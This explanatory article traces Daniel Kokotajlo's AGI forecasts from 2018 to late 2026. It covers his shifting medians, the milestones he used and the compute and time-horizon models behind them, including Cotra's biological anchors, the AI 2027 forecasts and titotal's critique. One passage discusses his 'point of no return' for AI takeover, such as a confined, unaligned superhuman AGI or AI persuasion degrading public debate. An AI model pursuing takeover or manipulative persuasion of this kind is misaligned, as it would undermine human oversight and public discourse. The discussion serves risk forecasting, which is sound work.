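# Daniel Kokotajlo's AGI forecast: how and why his median date changed

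## What the forecast measures and the dates he has given

Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher who forecasts when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. AGI loosely means AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. He began following the field around 2013, and his recorded numerical forecasts start in 2018. His best-known work, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), is a scenario in which a fictional company builds superhuman AI in 2027. People follow his forecasts partly because a scenario he wrote in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, anticipated export controls on AI chips and $100 million training runs. He testified to a US Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026, and the AI Futures Project, the group behind his recent forecasts, posted the testimony on its blog.

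### Median and mode

Kokotajlo's forecast is a probability distribution over years, and any single year he gives is a summary of it. He usually gives the median, the date by which he thinks there is a 50% chance that the milestone will have arrived. This can differ from the mode, the year he considers most likely.

Suppose a forecaster gives 10% to 2026, 25% to 2027, 18% to 2028 and 12% to 2029, and spreads the remaining 35% thinly over later years. The mode is 2027, but the median is 2028, because the running total is only 35% at the end of 2027 and passes 50% in the autumn of 2028. The median is later than the mode because the distribution has a long tail of later years.

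A year is also a coarse unit. If the same forecaster shifts five percentage points of probability from 2027 to the 2030s, the median moves from about the end of October 2028 to about the end of February 2029. The median year changes even though the date moves by only four months, and the mode does not change.

When *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, Kokotajlo's modal year was 2027 and his median was 2028. His co-author Eli Lifland said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that the scenario's timeline was similar to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. Scott Alexander, another co-author, explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that the median moved from 2027 to 2028 before publication, and that the team kept the story in 2027 because that was still Kokotajlo's modal year and because changing it would have been annoying. Several newspapers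 later compared the old mode with newer medians, an error that the group set out to correct in AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026).

### The milestones

AGI forecasters often speak of "timelines" without naming the event they are predicting. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, distinguishes six events, from the development of a system with particular capabilities to the death of everyone. Kokotajlo's statements since 2018 refer to more than six events.

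The earliest measure is human-machine intelligence parity, a question on the forecasting site Metaculus. An AI could meet the question's criteria before it outperformed top experts in all areas, though Lifland reports that Kokotajlo interpreted it at the time as close to that stronger standard.

In late 2020, Kokotajlo (2020) argued in *The date of AI Takeover* that what matters for planning is a different event, the "point of no return", when people working to reduce AI risk lose the ability to reduce it significantly. That day might come years before any AI holds political power. In one of his examples, a superhuman AGI is still confined, but nobody knows how to align it and competitors will soon build their own. In another, which does not require AGI, AI is unimpressive at everything except persuasion, and persuasion tools have damaged public debate so badly that no government will take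 the risk seriously.

A critic objected in the comments on *The date of AI Takeover* that no such date exists as a fact about the world. The critic argued that the point of no return depends on which interventions one has in mind, just as the point when a falling ball becomes unstoppable depends on the strength of the net available to catch it. Kokotajlo largely agreed, and replied that he had defined the point relative to a "we" with some present amount of influence. Two people with identical expectations about AI could therefore give different dates for the point of no return, and no later observation would cleanly show which of them was right.

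In November 2023 he used a more concrete milestone, the time when it would be possible to automate 99% of the jobs that were then fully remote. Actual automation could come later, since employers might take years to use what the technology allows. In April 2025 Alexander gave Kokotajlo's median for the "intelligence explosion", the phase in which AI does AI research and each advance speeds up the next.

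His recent forecasts define AGI more firmly, as Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI). The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines TED-AI as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A reader asked in the comments whether this includes visual and spatial tasks, such as a mechanical engineer's design of an assembly with hundreds of components, and was told that it does.

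The other recent milestones concern AI companies automating their own work. Automated Coder (AC) is the point at which such a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model published with *AI 2027* instead used superhuman coder (SC), which the AI Futures Project describes as similar to AC but somewhat stronger. Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) extends the idea from coding to research. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines it roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI.

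### The dates

Lifland compiled Kokotajlo's medians up to January 2026 for the AI Futures Project's clarification, usually with a quotation. The group's three later updates extend the record to November 2026, and two public comments by Kokotajlo, from August 2020 and about a year later, fill a gap near the start. "AGI, undefined" marks statements in which he discussed AGI or his AI timelines without giving a definition.

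| Date of forecast | Median | Milestone | Kind of source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 2070 | Human-machine parity | Inferred by others from 30% by 2040 |
| Early 2020 | about 2050 | Human-machine parity | Inferred by others from 40% by 2040 |
| August 2020 | late 2034 | Human-level AGI | Stated at the time, as a full distribution |
| November 2020 | 2030 | Point of no return | Stated at the time |
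| August 2021 | 2029 | AGI, undefined | Recalled later |
| About a year after August 2020 | 2030 | Human-level AGI | Stated at the time |
| Early 2022 | 2029 | AGI, undefined | Recalled later |
| December 2022 | 2027 | AGI, undefined | Recalled later |
| November 2023 | 2027 | 99% of fully remote jobs automatable | Stated at the time |
| January 2024 | 2027 | AGI, undefined | Recalled later |
| February 2024 | about early 2027 | AGI, undefined | Stated at the time |
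| January 2025 | 2027 | AGI, undefined | Stated at the time |
| February 2025 | 2028 | AGI, undefined | Stated at the time |
| April 2025 | 2028 | Intelligence explosion | Stated at the time, by a co-author |
| August 2025 | end of 2029 | AGI, undefined | Stated at the time |
| November 2025 | around 2030 | AGI, undefined | Stated at the time |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | TED-AI | Stated at the time |
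| About January 2026 | late 2029 | AC | Recalled in April 2026 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | TED-AI | Inferred from a stated shift of about 1.5 years |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | AC | Stated at the time |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | AC | Stated at the time |
| August 2026 | about the end of 2028 | SAR | Recalled in November 2026 |
| November 2026 | 2027 | SAR | Stated at the time, jointly with co-authors |
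| November 2026 | near the end of 2027 | TED-AI | Inferred from the team's range of probabilities |

Some of the movement in these dates comes from comparing different milestones. Around January 2026, Kokotajlo's median was late 2029 for AC and December 2030 for TED-AI. In August 2026 he expected AC in November 2027 and SAR about a year after that. The choice of milestone therefore changes the date by roughly a year at any given moment. Between January's TED-AI date and August's AC date there is a gap of three years, but the AC date itself moved only about two years earlier. The forecasts' assumptions have also changed, and since August 2026 they have included AI development going as fast as is technically feasible.

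The last row is the least certain of the recent ones. In November, Lifland and colleagues gave probabilities ranging from 35% to 65% for TED-AI before 2028. Because that range includes 50%, Kokotajlo's median is near the end of 2027, but it could be before or after that date.

These dates don't show how uncertain Kokotajlo was. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave the spread for AC. Kokotajlo saw a 10% chance of it arriving by January 2027, ten months before his median, and a 10% chance of it arriving later than April 2030, more than two years after his median. This spread was narrow by the team's standards. Lifland's median was January 2030, and his 90th percentile was October 2070.

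### How reliable the early record is

Lifland inferred the two oldest medians, for 2018 and early 2020, from probabilities Kokotajlo gave for 2040. The 2018 median is the less certain of the two. Lifland cautioned that 30% by 2040 "maybe" means something like 2070, and a single probability does not determine the median. If the chance of arrival is the same every year, 30% over the 22 years from 2018 to 2040 implies a median 22 × ln 2 / ln(1/0.7) ≈ 43 years out, or about 2061. If the probability is instead spread evenly over calendar years, the median is about 2055. The same two assumptions applied to the 40% he gave in early 2020 yield about 2047 and 2045, much closer to Lifland's 2050. There is good evidence that Kokotajlo's expected date moved earlier between 2018 and 2020, but not that it moved by twenty years.

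Lifland's list then goes from 2050 in early 2020 to 2030 in November of that year, but it omits a forecast Kokotajlo made in between. In August 2020 he posted a complete distribution in a public thread where forecasters drew their timelines to human-level AGI. Its median was 2034.8, and he described it as his all-things-considered forecast, meaning his final view after weighing other people's opinions. This was much earlier than the June 2047 median of a mixture of the thread's leading forecasts, weighted by readers' votes, and another participant treated his answer as a marker for the earliest plausible AGI. The August forecast is the best evidence of his views from before 2023 because it is a whole distribution that he posted himself, for a milestone close to AGI. Including it places most of the supposed twenty-year drop before the autumn.

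The rest of the drop may be partly an artefact of comparing two milestones. The 2030 date from November 2020 is his median for the point of no return, which he argued could come years before AGI. About a year after his first post in the thread, he returned to write that his median had "shifted to the left a bit" and was now 2030. On a single milestone, then, his median moved from late 2034 to 2030, and the move may have taken until some time in 2021. The list gives 2029 for August 2021, based on a later recollection that his median had been "something like 2029". The one-year difference is minor because both figures are rounded, but the comment he made at the time deserves more weight.

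The entries for 2022, which cover the move from 2029 to 2027, are the weakest after those for 2018 and early 2020. In the December 2022 entry, Kokotajlo says his timelines had shortened somewhat since his 2021 story, but the quoted remark gives no new year. Support for 2027 comes from February 2025, when he wrote that his median had been 2027 since 2022. There is little reason to doubt this statement about his own view, but it does not say when in 2022 the median changed. The list is also inconsistent about when he joined OpenAI. In one entry Kokotajlo recalls having a 2029 median when he joined "in early 2022"; in the next, Lifland writes that he joined in late 2022 and that his median dropped to 2027. If he joined early in the year, the drop could have come most of a year after he arrived, but if he joined late, it came almost at once. The correct date therefore matters to any claim that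 he lowered his median because of what he saw inside the company.

The record is much more reliable from November 2023 onwards, because nearly every entry is based on something Kokotajlo or a co-author wrote at the time. The remaining imprecision comes from rounding. When Kokotajlo named only a year, Lifland plotted the middle of it, so Kokotajlo's median could have moved by several months in either direction while the plot stayed at 2027. It may have drifted later. In February 2024 he wrote that a 50% chance of AGI was about three years away, which points to early 2027, and in January 2025 he still gave 2027 as his median year, only a month before he moved it to 2028.

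## Why the median fell to 2030 and then to 2027

### The argument of August 2020

Kokotajlo's August 2020 forecast depended mainly on how much computing power it would take to train a transformative AI, meaning one that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. He measured this in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten, above the models of the time. If five more OOMs were enough, he argued, transformative AI would probably arrive within about five years. AI companies were spending far less on training than they could afford, so they could greatly increase computing power by buying more of the chips already on sale. Forecasters call this spare room an overhang. If transformative AI needed between five and seven more OOMs, companies would use up the overhang and then need an enormous project to go further. If it needed more than about seven, the methods of 2020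 would not be enough, and progress would have to wait for new ideas.

He considered this middle case less likely than the other two, because the requirement would have to fall within a narrow range. The resulting distribution peaks early, while compute is growing fastest, and then has a long tail. His reasoning resembled that of Ethan Perez, another forecaster in the thread, who gave a 25% chance that scaling up and combining existing techniques would produce AGI, with a median of 2029 if it did. Perez got the 25% by multiplying the chances of three steps: 3/4 for a human-level language model, 2/3 for adding vision and 1/2 for adding the ability to act. He spread the remaining probability evenly over the century, except for 15% that he left for AGI arriving after 2100 or never. Kokotajlo raised the 25% to 30% and also left 15% for after 2100.

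The early and late cases alone don't produce his median of late 2034. If he had put 30% on the five years to August 2025 and spread another 55% evenly over the years from then to 2100, each of those years would get about 0.7%, and the total would not reach 50% until about 2052. To reach 50% by late 2034, he needed another 20 percentage points in the nine years after 2025, or about three times as much per year. Some of that extra probability may have come from the early case taking longer than expected. But he also said that he put plenty of probability around 2030, which would leave time for projects on the scale of the Manhattan Project. The median therefore seems to have depended a good deal on the middle case, which he had called the least likely.

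The main objection in the thread was that Kokotajlo had neglected the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long projects take. The participant who raised it said that even if AI research was on the right path, AGI might require large, well-coordinated projects, and asked how long the Large Hadron Collider had taken to build. Kokotajlo replied that AGI could require such projects, but only if the compute requirement landed in the narrow middle range. He then softened the point, saying that this was probably about as likely as AGI arriving very soon, and admitted that he probably hadn't allowed enough for the planning fallacy. His reply was incomplete because the objection applies to the early case too, since engineers still have to make a much larger training run work after the company has bought the chips.

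### Cotra's model with different inputs

A month later Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published a draft report that turned this kind of reasoning into a formal model, known as biological anchors. The model starts with a probability distribution over C, the compute needed to train transformative AI with the algorithms of 2020. Better algorithms divide that requirement by a factor k(t), which grows over time. Larger budgets and cheaper hardware increase A(t), the compute a developer can afford in year t. The probability of transformative AI by year t is the probability that C / k(t) ≤ A(t).

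Cotra estimated C in six ways, most of them comparisons with biology. The table gives the median for each, how far that median is from the roughly 3 × 10²³ operations used to train GPT-3 (OpenAI's 2020 language model), and how long Cotra expected algorithmic progress to take to halve the requirement.

| Basis of the estimate | Median C, in operations | OOMs above GPT-3 | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
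| Computation in one human brain while growing up | 10²⁸ | 4.5 | 3.5 years |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³¹ | 7.5 | 3 years |
| Model with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10 | 3 years |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 11 | 2 years |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁸ | 14.5 | 2 years |
| Computation in all animal brains over evolution | 10⁴¹ | 17.5 | 2 years |

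"Horizon" here means how long an AI must act before it gets feedback. Balancing a broom gives feedback in under a second, while feedback on running a company can take months or years. Cotra put most of her probability on the medium and long horizons, and her median for transformative AI was about 2050.

Kokotajlo liked Cotra's model but disagreed with its inputs. In *AI Timelines* (Cotra, Kokotajlo and colleagues), a written dialogue from November 2023, he said he had compared the model with about half a dozen alternatives in 2020, including surveys of AI scientists, extrapolation of world economic output and inference from stock prices, and thought they were all worse. Elsewhere he likened Cotra's framework to a climate model, and the simpler methods to extending a line through past temperatures. He also defended its flexibility, because someone who thinks data is the real bottleneck can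 enter a higher requirement. But he thought the distribution for C should be substantially lower, and he worried that C would fall faster than Cotra's rate of roughly one OOM per decade. On her medians, only the first row of the table lies within the five OOMs he expected companies to cover quickly.

Kokotajlo later recalled going through Cotra's spreadsheet, changing each parameter to the value he thought more accurate, and getting a median of about 2030. A critic responded that if the same model can give 2030 or 2050, forecasters must start from intuition and choose the parameters afterwards. Kokotajlo answered that he thought working with the model had changed his intuitions, though he found cause and effect hard to separate and agreed that intuition still played a central role. The order of events partly supports the critic, because Kokotajlo's median was already late 2034 before Cotra's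 draft became public. Unless he had seen an earlier version, the spreadsheet can account for only the last few years of the fall to 2030.

His best-known argument for a lower requirement is a thought experiment in his 2021 post *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*. He asked readers to imagine that researchers in 2020 suddenly had a trillion times more compute but no new ideas, and he sketched what they might build, including a vastly larger language model, an agent trained on a huge range of games, and a simulation of evolution. If at least one of these would probably be transformative, then most of the distribution for C lies within twelve OOMs of 2020's models. Some of that probability must then lie in the first few OOMs, unless there is a reason to concentrate it all near the twelfth.

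To see how this shortens a forecast, suppose someone gives an 80% chance that twelve OOMs would be enough and spreads it evenly across them. Each OOM gets 6.7%, and the first five get 33%, close to what Kokotajlo had assigned to them. The claim that twelve OOMs would probably be enough is fairly strong, since they would be enough in four of the six rows even on Cotra's medians. The even spread is more doubtful, because anyone who trusts the genome and medium-horizon estimates has a reason to put much of the probability at ten or eleven OOMs, which companies could not reach in the 2020s.

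By 2021 he was confident enough to summarise his case in a document titled *The Master Argument for <10-year Timelines*. He pointed readers to it when posting on the Effective Altruism Forum as kokotajlod.

### The revision of 2021 and "What 2026 Looks Like"

In the follow-up comment that gave 2030 as his median, Kokotajlo also put somewhat less probability on 2020–2025 than before. He had become more aware that scaling up compute takes a great deal of software engineering as well as money, and that scaling it by four or more orders of magnitude requires chip makers to build new factories. Also, 2020 had passed without AGI. A reader suggested that he was now too pessimistic, because the number of publicly known large language models had grown from at most ten to between 10 and 100, and the engineering effort devoted to scaling could grow 10,000-fold by 2025. Kokotajlo thought this plausible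 but didn't know.

All the reasons he gave for the revision would make his median later, yet it moved almost five years earlier. For both changes to happen, he must have shifted probability from after 2034 to the late 2020s. The most likely cause is his work with Cotra's model, which he didn't mention in that comment.

*What 2026 Looks Like*, the scenario Kokotajlo wrote in August 2021, is an imperfect guide to his median because its plot ran about two years ahead of it. The scenario stops in 2026, and he never published the promised sequel. He later wrote that the plot had been heading for AI capable of advanced strategic planning by 2027 and superintelligence in 2028, while his own 50% date for AGI was about 2030. The scenario also seemed less extreme to specialists than to outsiders. He remembered acquaintances at Anthropic and OpenAI telling him that it seemed about right.

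### The move to 2027

OpenAI hired Kokotajlo for its policy team a year after that scenario, according to Astral Codex Ten, and the job limited how much he could speculate in public. His median moved to 2027 during 2022, but he said little about why. For December 2022, the AI Futures Project quotes a later note on *What 2026 Looks Like* that gives no reason for the change. In 2023 he wrote, again without giving a reason, that he now expected a faster takeoff (a quicker rise from the first powerful systems to superintelligence) and probably slightly shorter timelines.

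His fullest statement dates from early 2024, when he was still at OpenAI. He wrote that he couldn't discuss all his reasons, but that people could mostly work them out from public information. He also wrote that he had learned some things that lengthened his timelines and others that shortened them, and that events had gone mostly as he expected. This doesn't explain a two-year change. It suggests that he wasn't relying mainly on a secret result, but readers couldn't check that.

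Better evidence comes from the 2023 dialogue, in which Kokotajlo told Cotra that he had lost much of his earlier enthusiasm for comparing AI models with the human brain. He used to think that models had far too few parameters, so even a team of fast AI engineers would run out of easy improvements and have to wait for bigger computers. Dropping that belief would have lowered his estimate of the compute required and moved his median earlier. But he didn't say when he changed his mind, so the link to 2022 is only an inference.

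Kokotajlo also did not simply adopt the outlook of his employer, OpenAI. When a reader asked about chief executive Sam Altman's prediction of a "very slow takeoff", Kokotajlo replied that he thought many people at the company were mistaken.

### The dialogue with Cotra and Erdil

As of November 2023, Kokotajlo's median estimate was 4 years until AI could do 99% of the jobs that were then fully remote. Cotra's median was 13 years, and that of Ege Erdil, of the research group Epoch, was 40.

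Kokotajlo and Cotra still shared the compute-based model, and he attributed much of their disagreement to his estimate of the training requirement, which was a few orders of magnitude lower than hers. Part of that gap came from the horizon question, which concerns how long each training task needs to be. He thought developers could train an AI mostly on short tasks and add a small number of long ones. He suggested 100 trillion short predictions and at most 100 million tasks that each last a million seconds, or about twelve days. If a short prediction covers one second, adding the long tasks would at most double the total amount of experience. If all 100 trillion examples lasted a million seconds, the total would be six orders of magnitude larger than for the short predictions alone.

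Cotra largely agreed with this view by then, but they still disagreed about how much work was left. She pointed out that language models were still poor at learning new skills from a few examples and behaved erratically on strange or adversarial inputs. Kokotajlo answered that AI agents could notice and recover from their errors without learning to avoid them all. He doubted that it would take ten years and four orders of magnitude more compute to get from GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, to an AI that could do an OpenAI engineer's work at ten times the speed. Four orders of magnitude sounded about right to Cotra, since that was less than two full generations of GPT models.

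They also disagreed about what such an engineer would achieve. Kokotajlo, by then on one of OpenAI's capabilities teams, thought its research could go roughly ten times faster with one, even if the supply of chips grew no faster. Cotra expected a tenfold speed-up only after companies had reorganised their work around the new systems. The 2020 argument about the overhang also came up again. Kokotajlo thought it more likely than not that transformative AI would arrive before companies ran out of compute they could simply buy. Cotra thought it would more likely come afterwards, when growth in compute would depend on expanding chip production, which is slower.

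Kokotajlo now conceded more about the planning fallacy than he had in 2020. He said he had been wrong to assume that at least one company would enthusiastically pursue the fastest route to AGI. AI products had also taken longer than expected, and Cotra remarked that those of 2023 were about what she had imagined for 2021. But Kokotajlo argued that such delays add a few years and do not raise the compute requirement. He also expected AI companies to use new systems internally well before turning them into polished products, and to automate much of the work of fixing problems.

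Cotra's best argument was that uncertainty about any one obstacle tends to push a four-year median later, because there is so little room for it to move earlier. Erdil asked why this would not apply to a twenty-year median as well, and Cotra replied that large, society-wide changes happen much more often over twenty years than over four. Kokotajlo had also assumed that governments and companies would delay AI by no more than a year, so a longer delay was another way the date could move later.

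Erdil doubted the shared model. He gave a 50% chance that, thirty years on, a model of this kind would turn out to have captured most of what mattered. If it did, he would roughly agree with Cotra, but if it didn't, he saw no clear path to AGI and defaulted to much longer timescales. He also thought Kokotajlo had left too little room for unexpected problems. Kokotajlo objected that the planning fallacy is no reason to discount a measured trend, just as nobody halves the slope of Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, to allow for it. This is a good defence of his compute projections, but it doesn't establish how much compute is enough to automate remote work, which was the weaker part of the forecast.

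The dialogue did not change his median. In February 2024 he sketched a distribution with 15% on each of 2024, 2025 and 2026, 10% on 2027, 5% on each of the next two years, 3% on 2030 and 2% on each year after that. This adds up to 45% by the end of 2026 and 55% by the end of 2027, which puts the median in the middle of 2027. Like his 2020 distribution, this one had an early peak and a long tail. When another commenter asked whether he really saw a 15% chance of AGI in 2024, he said he did, but that he wasn't confident in the exact split between 2024 and 2025.

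The distribution came up in a discussion of his personal finances, since he estimated that AGI would arrive, and that he would need his money, in three years. If AGI came that soon, he planned to donate much of the money to GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to people in poverty, and to efforts to make AGI go better.

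## Why the median moved back to 2028 and then to 2030

In February 2025 Kokotajlo moved his median from 2027 to 2028, the first clear shift to a later date in his recorded forecasts. In the post announcing the change, quoted by the AI Futures Project, he wrote that he had many reasons, but the main one was an argument that Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic were developing, known as "benchmarks and gaps". He added that it probably convinced him because events such as the slowdown in pretraining had already shaped his intuitions.

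Pretraining is the stage in which a language model learns to predict a huge body of text. The slowdown meant that enlarging this stage improved models less than before. This mattered to Kokotajlo because, since 2020, his case for early AGI had relied on companies quickly buying more compute. If each tenfold increase in compute now helped less, companies would need either more such increases or another way to use the compute. His original case for 2027 already included expected gains from one such use, training models to act as agents on long tasks.

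### Benchmarks and gaps

The finished version of the argument came out with *AI 2027* in April 2025. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) predicted when a superhuman coder (SC) would arrive. It defined an SC as an AI system that would let a company use 5% of its compute to run 30 times as many agents as it has research engineers, with each agent finishing coding tasks 30 times faster than the company's best engineer.

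The argument starts from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks made by METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do. Human engineers had a median score of 0.12 after two hours of work and 0.66 after eight. The best AI at the time, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored about 0.6 when it could make several attempts and keep the best. Lifland and Jurkovic set "saturation" at 1.5, roughly what the best human would average. The S-shaped curve they fitted to past scores reached that level in 2026.

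An AI that saturates RE-Bench could still be far from replacing an engineer, because the tasks are short, self-contained and automatically scored. The forecasters therefore listed what such an AI would still lack, and estimated how many months of progress, at the pace of 2024, each gap would take to cross. They also asked professional forecasters at the company FutureSearch to do the same. These are the median estimates:

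| Gap | What the AI must now handle | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Projects that take a human about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Engineering complexity | Codebases of more than 500,000 lines | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Feedback loops | Vague goals, with no tests supplied | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Parallel projects | Several codebases that interact | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Specialisation | The projects AI companies actually pursue | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
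| Cost and speed | 30 times as many agents, each 30 times faster | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Everything else | Unforeseen obstacles | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

Lifland's medians add up to about 42 months, Jurkovic's to 33 and FutureSearch's to 75. Forty-two months from some point in 2026 is between mid-2029 and mid-2030. The model gave an earlier date because its calculations included AI speeding up AI research along the way, so that later on, a month's worth of progress would take less than a calendar month.

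The model's code implemented this assumption incorrectly. For example, if AI progress is 1.1 times as fast today and 8.5 times as fast once an SC exists, Lifland and Jurkovic intended the factor at the halfway point to be 1.87, but the code produced 3.06. They reported in December 2025 that the bug had made the SC median about nine months too early. The published version of the argument that had persuaded Kokotajlo to lengthen his timelines therefore still predicted an SC too early under its own assumptions.

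Most of the disagreement with FutureSearch came from two rows of the table, complexity and feedback. In *Superhuman coding in AI 2027*, Schwarz gave the company's overall median for superhuman coding as 2033. *Comments on AI 2027* raises a more general objection, that people are bad at guessing which abilities a job requires, so they discover new gaps once AI has crossed the old ones. A defender of the forecast replied that earlier benchmarks had more obviously fallen far short of real work, but accepted the warning because people once thought playing chess well would require general intelligence. The model allows for this problem in its row for unforeseen obstacles, but nobody had data to estimate how large the allowance should be.

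### Time horizons

The April model also had a simpler method that extended a trend METR had measured. METR timed skilled people on a range of software tasks and then tested AIs on the same tasks. An AI's 80% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, at which the AI succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet it was 15 minutes. Horizons had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, but about every 3.5 months since 2024. The forecasters settled on a current doubling time of 4.5 months.

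Jurkovic and Lifland disagreed about how long a time horizon a superhuman coder (SC) needs. Jurkovic's median was a month and a half. Lifland's was ten years, because he thought METR's tasks were easier than real ones. Assuming 2,000 working hours in a year, it takes ten doublings to get from 15 minutes to Jurkovic's threshold and a little over sixteen to get to Lifland's. At a constant 4.5 months per doubling, that is 45 and 73 months respectively.

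Each forecaster also gave a 40% to 45% probability to "superexponential" growth, in which every doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. They reasoned that someone who can manage a one-month project needs few new skills for a two-month one, whereas moving from a one-day task to a two-day task may require more. On this curve, Jurkovic's threshold is 29 months away and Lifland's is 37. The shape of the curve therefore mattered more than the threshold, since the disagreement about whether an SC needs a horizon of weeks or of a decade changes the date by only eight months on this curve, but by more than two years otherwise.

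The table gives the median year for a superhuman coder (SC) from each method, and each forecaster's final estimate after adjusting for what the models left out. Lifland revised his versions in May after receiving feedback.

| | Lifland, April | Jurkovic, April | FutureSearch, April | Lifland, May |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizons | 2027 | 2027 | none | 2029 |
| Benchmarks and gaps | 2028 | 2027 | 2032 | 2030 |
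| Final view | 2030 | 2028 | 2033 | none |

Lifland added two years to his model's forecast because he expected the model to contain mistakes. Kokotajlo evidently did not add time for mistakes, since his median of 2028 was for AGI, which is a later milestone than a superhuman coder (SC).

### Why the scenario stayed in 2027

Kokotajlo later recalled that he had based the scenario's original date, his median when drafting began in early 2024, on his expectations about training agents and a crude early version of benchmarks and gaps. The team finished the draft in December 2024, then spent months revising it while the forecasting models were still changing. By publication, 2027 was only his modal year, and the authors acknowledged in a front-page footnote that their medians were somewhat later.

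Kokotajlo said that setting the story a year later would not have changed its implications, and that the team would have rewritten it if the models had made 2027 look implausible. One reader found the choice to keep 2027 disingenuous, given medians of 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Lifland. The choice is defensible because a story has to happen in a particular year. But the year in the title no longer matched the lead author's median, and the scenario reached far more people than the footnote did.

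### titotal's critique

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes under a pseudonym examined the code behind the April forecast. titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, objected most strongly to the superexponential curve. If H₀ is the starting horizon, T₀ the first doubling time and α the fraction by which each doubling shortens, the horizon after time t is

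H(t) = H₀ × 2ⁿ, where n = ln(1 − αt/T₀) / ln(1 − α).

As t approaches T₀/α, n grows without limit and the horizon becomes infinite. With the model's values, this happens after 4.5/0.1 = 45 months, whatever the starting horizon. A Reddit user tested this by starting the simulation at 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, and the most likely arrival date was still in 2026, although the median moved to 2035. The forecasters had also fixed α at 10% in every run. Two different curves that titotal fitted to the historical data matched it equally well, but one gave an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of only a few months.

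The other criticisms concerned how much the data had contributed to the forecast. The forecasters had entered their own dates for RE-Bench's saturation into the simulation instead of using the S-shaped curve. Projected backwards, the assumed research speed-ups implied that AI progress was already about 66% faster than in 2022, whereas Jurkovic's own estimate of AI's contribution was 3% to 30%. Kokotajlo and Alexander had also shared a graph as the forecast's prediction, although it did not come from the model.

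Lifland, replying for himself and Kokotajlo, conceded several errors, including the graph, and the team paid titotal a $500 bounty. But he defended using judgement to adjust the fitted curves, saying that the data alone could not cover everything that matters, and he argued that an imperfect published model was better than unexplained intuition. He noted that the revised versions still gave a roughly 25% to 40% chance of an SC by the end of 2027. He first wrote that the criticisms would not significantly move the team's overall median, but later edited his reply to say that they plausibly would. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* welcomed the substance of the critique but said it sometimes demanded too close a match with past data.

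titotal was right on the main point. The model mostly organised its makers' judgements, so its agreement with them was weak evidence that they were correct. This doesn't show that 2027 was implausible. It also fits Kokotajlo's account in February, when he suspected that his intuitions had made the argument convincing. It is harder to establish how much the criticism influenced his later dates. Lifland moved his AGI median from 2031 to 2033 in July, partly because of corrections to the model, but Kokotajlo had not studied the revised version closely at the time of the reply.

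### A year without a jump

Some time after publication, Kokotajlo put his 50% date at the end of 2028. In August 2025 he moved it to about the end of 2029, after a conversation with Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. He recommended Greenblatt's written analysis and said he agreed with its direction, though his own numbers were different.

In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt wrote that there had been good reasons to expect very fast progress in 2025. Companies were greatly expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success, and were completing much larger training runs. Greenblatt had thought this might produce a 50% time horizon of eight hours by August, but it didn't. Horizons were doubling about every 135 days, compared with 185 days in 2024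 and 210 over the long run, but there was no large jump, and a single model, OpenAI's o3, might account for the improvement. GPT-5 also didn't seem to be built on a much better pretrained model, which suggested that OpenAI saw little to gain from pretraining.

Greenblatt now expected the length of tasks AI could do to double about every 170 days. At that rate, AI would take four years to reach month-long tasks with 80% reliability, and longer to automate all of AI research. He lowered his probability of full automation by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%, but lowered his probability for the start of 2033 only from 50% to 45%.

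Kokotajlo's date was earlier than Greenblatt's for two reasons. He saw about a 35% chance that superexponential growth would make time horizons double twice as fast as Greenblatt expected, while Greenblatt put the chance at 10% or 15%. At that rate, AI would be able to do the month-long tasks in 2027 instead of 2029. Kokotajlo also expected a shorter gap between those tasks and automated research engineering, which Greenblatt thought would take perhaps two more years.

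This is better evidence for a later date than the spring model revisions, because it compares a prediction with what happened. But it is limited, since progress in 2025 was above the historical trend and disappointed only people who had expected a sharp acceleration. In November, Kokotajlo wrote that things were going somewhat slower than in *AI 2027*, and that he now usually told people "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though".

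### The December 2025 model

At the end of 2025, the group replaced its April models with a single model, described in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). The new model still extends METR's time-horizon trend, but it also accounts for the compute and staff used in AI research and for AI's effect on that research. With Lifland's median settings, it predicts a superhuman coder (SC) in December 2031. The old time-horizon method, with its superexponential curve, had predicted one in January 2027.

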